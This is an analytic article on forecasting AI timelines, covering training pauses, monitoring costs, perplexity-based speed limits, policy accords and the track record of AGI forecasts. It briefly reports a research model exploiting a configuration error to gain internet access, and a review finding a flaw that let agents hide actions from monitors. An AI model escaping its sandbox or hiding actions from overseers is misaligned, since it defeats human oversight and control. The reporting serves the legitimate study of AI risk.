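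The second pause came in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The two pauses add up to 25 days, but they probably delayed AI progress by less than that. The August restrictions on the Astra model show why, because other models took up most of the chips that Astra lost. OpenAI's percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in question and that total use fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* uses this to show how little restricting one model achieves, even at a company that wanted the restriction to work. That is fair about the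 overall pace, but the restriction was meant to contain Astra, and it did take chips away from the model that worried OpenAI.

Monitoring is the lasting burden. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its strongest models while they use tools, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models while they are monitored. OpenAI also recorded a 77% rise between January and September in the working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment, partly from new hires and partly from people who moved over from other research.

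### What each kind of slowdown does to a date

The table shows how several kinds of slowdown would affect the earlier example, in which a time horizon that doubles every four months grows from 16 hours to 2,000 in 28 months.

| Slowdown | Months to 2,000 hours | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0 |
| OpenAI's two pauses, if everything had stopped | 29 | 1 |
| A 20% monitoring cost on all computing | 29–30 | 1–1.6 |
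| A complete stop for six months | 34 | 6 |
| A cap at half the current pace, starting after a year | 44 | 16 |
| A cap at the older seven-month doubling time, starting now | 49 | 21 |
| A cap at half the current pace, starting now | 56 | 28 |

A pause delays AI progress by at most its own length, and usually by less, because chips keep arriving while training is stopped. If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, chips account for about 56% of the growth in effective compute. A company that stopped all training and research for six months, and then trained on all the chips delivered in the meantime, would be less than three months behind schedule. But its next model would be an unusually large jump, which people who want a pause hope to avoid.

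A safety overhead works like a small one-time cut in computing. With a 20% overhead, the same chips do 83% as much useful work. A company whose computing grows fourfold a year makes up that loss in about seven weeks, or about four if its algorithms keep improving at the usual rate. These times are upper estimates, since OpenAI monitors only some of its computing. If a slower supply of chips held growth in computing to 1.5x a year, making up the loss through chips alone would take more than five months.

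A cap on the rate is far more powerful because it applies to every remaining doubling. It is also the only one of the three that prevents a runaway, in which the horizon becomes infinite. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, holding the doubling time at four months would delay a 2,000-hour horizon by seven months. The same cap would not delay the forecast of somebody who expects steady growth.

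Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If they would otherwise reach that point in 28 months, gaining one year would mean cutting the pace by 30%, and gaining two would mean nearly halving it. If they would otherwise reach it in a year, which is closer to his warning about the internet, companies would have to slow to half speed to gain one year and to a third to gain two.

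### A limit based on perplexity

Any cap needs a measure of progress that companies can't easily dispute. In November 2026, Pachocki suggested one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Models began to solve famous open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he can't predict what they will be.

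He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. Unlike a cap on speed, the limit delays companies only if they would reach it before the milestone. If they would reach the limit in five months and the milestone takes a year, the delay is seven months, but if the milestone takes three months, there is no delay.

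At the recent rate of progress, there is little time to negotiate. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. Going from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to the range that worries Pachocki would take roughly three years at the old rate but takes five or six months at the new one, and OpenAI had already started before he published.

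Amodei attributes the speedup mainly to AI's own contribution, but Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep fall in perplexity mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. A limit on results would apply in either case. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

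Perplexity doesn't measure gains made after pre-training, however, and reasoning models got much of their ability that way. A company could stay under the limit and still make its models far more capable. Scores also depend on the test data, and no other developer has published comparable figures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and Pachocki expects smaller drops in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. A fixed limit on the yearly drop would therefore allow larger gains in ability over time.

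### What governments have done

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire independent auditors, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

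None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models, so the accord by itself should add little delay to a forecast beyond what the audits cause. It matters to pacing mainly because the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives them a forum for Amodei's second step.

The US government also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 pulled in June, according to a passing mention in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), which gives no details. By September Vonk was using the model's successor, Fable 5.1. Withdrawing a product costs a company revenue but doesn't stop it from using the model in its own research, and a runaway would begin inside the company.

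The bill that Sanders and Casar published in September to ban superintelligence would go much further, since an effective ban would delay a singularity for as long as it lasted. There is no international agreement to slow down. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a campaign called Team Human is demanding one.

### Would a slowdown hold?

Competition is the main reason to doubt that a deliberate slowdown would delay AI progress for long. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind and doesn't slow down. If the leaders stop, the rival catches up in six months. If they halve their pace, it catches up in a year, and by then the frontier is also six months behind where it would have been. A slowdown by the leaders alone can therefore delay the frontier by about the length of their lead, whether they stop or only slow down. The delay could be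 longer if the rival depends on copying the leaders, because it would then slow down too. This is partly why Amodei wants better protection against the theft of models.

Verification is the second problem. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other uses, while a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties, but building the inspections and trust took decades. Even checking a cooperative company is hard. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier that year found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

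Amodei's call has not visibly slowed his own company either. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast, but the period it studied ended less than seven weeks after the essay, too soon to test the policy. Still, Anthropic had announced no limit on its own pace and had committed only to the evaluators.

There are better reasons to expect a slowdown than there were in 2023. The dangers are no longer hypothetical, and accidents have already made OpenAI stop training twice, at its own expense. Only a few companies would have to agree at first, because Anthropic and OpenAI dominate frontier AI, and the chief executives of both say they want a slower pace. The companies also share an interest in slowing down, since an accident at one could bring regulation on all of them. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI admits it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement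 safely. An accident that harmed many people could also change Trump's position faster than written arguments could.

On this evidence, more short pauses and higher safety costs are very likely, and together they might push a forecast back by a few months. A binding cap could push it back by years, but the cap would need at least the US government's support, and probably China's as well to last.

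### Putting the slowdown back into a forecast

A forecaster can account for a possible slowdown by averaging two forecasts, one with a slowdown and one without, weighted by how likely each case is. Without a slowdown, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range is a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. If there were a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would reduce the 50% to 15%, the overall chance would be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 40%.

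This calculation assumes a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI advances, but rapid progress and the accidents that come with it are what would persuade governments to act. If the chance of a slowdown is 50% in the cases where AI would otherwise arrive before 2028 and 10% in the rest, the average is still 30%, but the overall chance of arrival before 2028 falls to about 33%.

Such a calculation should count only the slowdowns that the underlying trend leaves out. OpenAI's measured progress up to October already reflects its two pauses and the resources it spent on monitoring, so counting those again would make the predicted date too late.

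## From mixed evidence to a date: forecasts, their record and how to combine them

Nobody knows whether AI's help with research will compound, how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, or whether governments will step in. Anyone who wants to forecast a date has to assign each possibility a probability and combine them. For decades, people have predicted when human-level AI will arrive, so there is a record to check first, although most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

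### What became of the early dates

Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030. It did not appear before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. A 25-year range is easy to get right, so he will deserve only modest credit if he turns out to be correct.

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he has kept the 2029 date ever since. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The roboticist Hans Moravec said in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. All three estimated how many calculations a second the brain performs and when computers would match it. AI Futures Project thinks this method has done surprisingly well compared with what most people expected at the time. But Moravec used it to get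 dates 30 years apart, and anyone who looks back for good forecasts will tend to pick the ones that look good now.

Cotra's 2020 forecast was based on the computing needed to train a brain, not just to run one. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Davidson later built a model in which AI also speeds up its own development, and got 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with current data his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

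### What surveys of experts measure

The median forecasts of the 2,778 AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey were 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The 69-year gap is surprising because occupations consist of tasks. Perhaps the word "occupation" made the researchers include the time that places like hospitals and building sites would take to adopt the machines. Their answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

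The 2022 round of the same survey gave a median of 2060 for machines that do every task, so the median moved 13 years closer in one year. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, looked at five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years. It considered none of the groups especially reliable.

There are still reasons to ask experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that political experts have done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But it argues that progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular over long periods, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs. It adds that an average of many forecasts usually beats one from a randomly chosen person.

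Superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting ordinary events, are an alternative to specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers their estimates of catastrophic risk, which are much lower than the specialists'. One reason is that superforecasters did better at estimating the range of effects that aid programmes would have after two to nine years, though the paper calls the evidence scant. In a 2025 study, however, superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work.

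### A one-year test

Forecasts for a single year are much easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* graded survey forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
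| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

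The benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the forecasters were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but many forecasters had also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew about 4.8-fold.

In a one-year test of benchmark predictions, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. So we can't use a good record over one year to decide whose date to trust. Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree mainly about what benchmark scores imply about real work, and this kind of test can't settle that.

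### Nineteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project has published more of the revisions to its forecasts than most forecasters, but these are easy to misread because the group has used different summary figures, such as the most likely year and the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they considered most likely, and afterwards added a note that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, with the rest spread over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2030. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept the original year partly because changing it would have been annoying.

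The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of a new one. It also lists the two main forecasters' medians for AGI, which the group now defines as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

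| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The gap between them shrank from 31 years to about four. They may both have learned from the same events, but they also began working together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

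In December 2025, the group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from fixing the model. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The old model had ignored that software gets harder to improve, and it had a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and revised settings added roughly a year each.

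By April 2026, coding progress had been faster than the group expected, and Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, while Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, respectively. METR then reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, although his own median for it had been about 2030.

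The December correction mainly lowered the estimate of AI's effect on research, but METR then found that effect to be surprisingly large. If METR is right, the original scenario, despite the errors in the calculations behind it, described November 2026 better than the corrected model did.

The group's scoring of its scenario depends heavily on the choice of measures. Second Thoughts objected to the early-2026 estimate that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. It argued that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%, but still judged uplift to be furthest behind. Three months later, they judged AI's contribution to be five months ahead of the scenario.

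### Good updating or overreaction?

A forecaster who expects to revise a timeline in a particular direction should revise it now. Kokotajlo broke this rule in December 2025, when he wrote that he had private information and expected his next update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines.

For a yes-or-no question that starts at probability *p*, the squares of all later changes in the forecast should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average by the time the answer is known. Starting from 50%, that total is 0.25. A change of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so about six such changes would reach it. If the AI Futures Project's three large revisions since April 2025 were each about that size, they add up to roughly half the expected total. That would be suspicious for a question that will stay open for decades, but not for one that may be settled in 2027.

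The best argument that the group updated well is that Kokotajlo said beforehand what would change his mind. In December 2025 he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. The evidence he listed that would change his mind was benchmark trends that held steady or sped up, better data on coding uplift, and AI revenue that grew at least fourfold in 2026. Benchmark trends didn't slow, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had already grown 3.5-fold by August.

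An event with a 4% chance also justifies a big change. If you were 90% confident in a model that gave the event a 4% chance and 10% confident in a rival that gave it a 40% chance, the rival's chance of being right would rise to 53% after the event (0.04 out of 0.04 + 0.036). But this assumes the event really happened, and METR's estimate is uncertain.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have overreacted to METR's findings. He had largely confirmed those findings in an earlier explainer but then grew less comfortable with them. His most important objection is that the report measures how far AI has automated AI research, which is not evidence about the next step, from a superhuman researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field. People with long timelines often think that step will be slow because AI needs data from outside AI research,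 so the report gives them no reason to change their minds.

He also suspects that extra chips for experiments explain much of the speedup, since a company whose researchers became more productive would give them more chips. In one model he cites, doubling the growth of experimental computing would by itself speed up progress 1.24x. He finds the staff estimates implausible too, because if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. He calculates that OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply a speedup of about 1.3x. He also finds it odd that Google DeepMind recently returned to the front with its Gemini models if better internal AI determines which company leads.

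Davidson, whose estimates of the returns to research were only slightly above 1, draws a similar distinction but is more convinced. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) presents the findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, and as moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. So a large move in the date for SAR is defensible, but the group's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends more on the step that METR did not study.

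Mowshowitz gives a different answer in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argues that people who made a major update in November were right to, but must have made a mistake earlier, since the companies had already been reporting a speedup. If he is right, the swing reflects how much people trusted the companies and is a poor guide to the evidence.

### The current spread

These forecasts are for different events and come from different dates, so they don't contradict each other as much as the years suggest.

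| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
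| Alexander, 2026 | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |

Metaculus is a forecasting website and Manifold is a prediction market. Patel's forecast shows the most striking individual change, because earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's results in mathematics were a major reason for his shift. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still think those risks are a few years away, not a few months.

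In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project but sides with Lifland's later numbers, partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons". The probability he gives to AGI arriving after 2045 mainly allows for the possibility that he is fundamentally wrong about everything.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Repeating a question to the same panel makes changes of opinion easier to track than one-off surveys do. An early question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. The institute presented the average expert answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by then. But an expert who was sure progress would be slow, and who expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", would have answered 25%. The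 institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. By the eighth wave, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel was being asked about AGI directly.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, which weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. But about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Success at ordinary questions may therefore not carry over to "When will TED-AI arrive if nobody slows down?", which is a conditional question about an event with no precedent.

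### A worked mixture

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2030 if nobody deliberately slows down. She guesses the chance of arrival in each of three futures, in which progress accelerates, holds its pace or stalls. The numbers are only an illustration.

| | Accelerates | Holds pace | Stalls | Overall chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2030 | 90% | 45% | 10% | |
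| Weights of a forecaster who leans towards acceleration | 40% | 35% | 25% | 54% |
| Weights of a forecaster who leans towards a stall | 20% | 35% | 45% | 38% |

The overall chance is the weighted average, 0.4 × 90% + 0.35 × 45% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 54%. Moving 20 points of weight from "accelerates" to "stalls" lowers it by 16 points, because the chances in those two futures are 80 points apart. Raising the chance in the middle case from 45% to 55% would add only 3.5 points. How likely each future is therefore matters much more than the details of the middle case.

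The same method gives a whole distribution if she adds more years.

| Arrival by the end of | Accelerates | Holds pace | Stalls | Overall, weights 40/35/25 | Overall, weights 20/35/45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 55% | 10% | 2% | 26% | 15% |
| 2030 | 90% | 45% | 10% | 54% | 38% |
| 2035 | 98% | 85% | 25% | 75% | 61% |
| 2045 | 99% | 95% | 50% | 85% | 76% |

The median is about 2030 with the weights that favour acceleration and about 2033 with the other weights. Both distributions have a long tail, with a 15% and 24% chance respectively that TED-AI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2045. The tail comes almost entirely from the future in which progress stalls, so leaving that future out makes a forecast far too confident that TED-AI will have arrived by late dates. It's important to average the probabilities, not the dates. If the medians in the three futures are 2028, 2031 and 2045,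 their weighted average is 2033, three years later than the median of the mixture.

Forecasters also widen their distributions to allow for mistakes they haven't found. In August, Halstead thought his model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 was too confident, and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. In 2025, Lifland's model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he forecast 2030 because he suspected unknown errors, and the model did turn out to contain some. In December 2025, Kokotajlo widened his forecast in both directions, to a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

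### Counting each piece of evidence once

The forecaster who leans towards a stall now reads METR's report. She thinks such a report would be four times as likely if progress were accelerating, and twice as likely if it were steady, as it would be if progress were about to stall. She multiplies her weights of 20% for acceleration, 35% for steady progress and 45% for a stall by 4, 2 and 1, then rescales them to add up to 100%. They become 41%, 36% and 23%, almost the same as the weights that favoured acceleration, and her chance of arrival by 2030 rises from 38% to 55%.

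Then she learns that Kokotajlo, Christiano and Lifland have all shortened their timelines, and she multiplies her weights by 4, 2 and 1 again. Her probability rises to 70%. But all three had read the same report she had, so she has counted it twice. She should adjust again only for whatever else they knew, such as Christiano's view of AI's results in mathematics.

Double counting can also happen inside a single forecast. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the group's three methods of predicting when an Automated Coder would arrive gave "basically the same answer, independently". But he had chosen the settings for all three. The group says it tried not to look at the results first, but concedes it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

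### How far one measurement should move a trend

Uncertain evidence deserves less weight. If our forecaster thinks that catching up with rivals or buying more chips could have produced much the same report, she might use factors of 2, 1.5 and 1 instead. Her estimate then rises to 47%, about half the increase she got with the earlier factors.

For a trend, the usual rule weights the old estimate and the new measurement by how precise each is. Suppose she expected AI to be speeding up progress by 1.2x, give or take 0.2, and a measurement gives 1.7x, give or take 0.5. The measurement gets a weight of 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.5²), or 14%, and her new estimate is 1.27x. If she had been as unsure of her own figure as of the measurement, the measurement would get a weight of 50% and her new estimate would be 1.45x.

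Much of the dispute about overreaction therefore concerns how confident people should have been before November. A doubling time that has held for years is good evidence that next year will be similar, but AI only recently began to do much of the research, so there is little history for judging how much it speeds up progress. The AI Futures Project's filter nevertheless treats an uncertain measurement as nearly exact, because it keeps only the simulations that match a 1.7x speedup.

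### What earlier technologies can tell us

Some forecasters take an outside view, starting from the record of past technologies and predictions. Electricity and computers took decades to transform the economy, every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off, and the first date Moravec predicted for human-level AI passed without it. These forecasters give runaway AI progress a low probability and need strong evidence to raise it.

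It is hard to choose which past technologies to compare AI with. AI might be able to do the research that improves it, which no earlier technology could, so their record is weak evidence about AI. Forecasters who relied on ordinary growth rates also got AI revenue for 2025 wrong. Computer hardware and solar power improved steadily for decades, which is evidence against both a stall and runaway progress.

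The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, so by this rule that growth would continue until about 2033, but the faster growth since early 2024 would last only until about 2029. Our forecaster should therefore move some weight from "accelerates" to "holds pace". If she starts from the 40/35/25 weights and moves 10 points this way, her probability of TED-AI by 2030 falls from 54% to about 50%.
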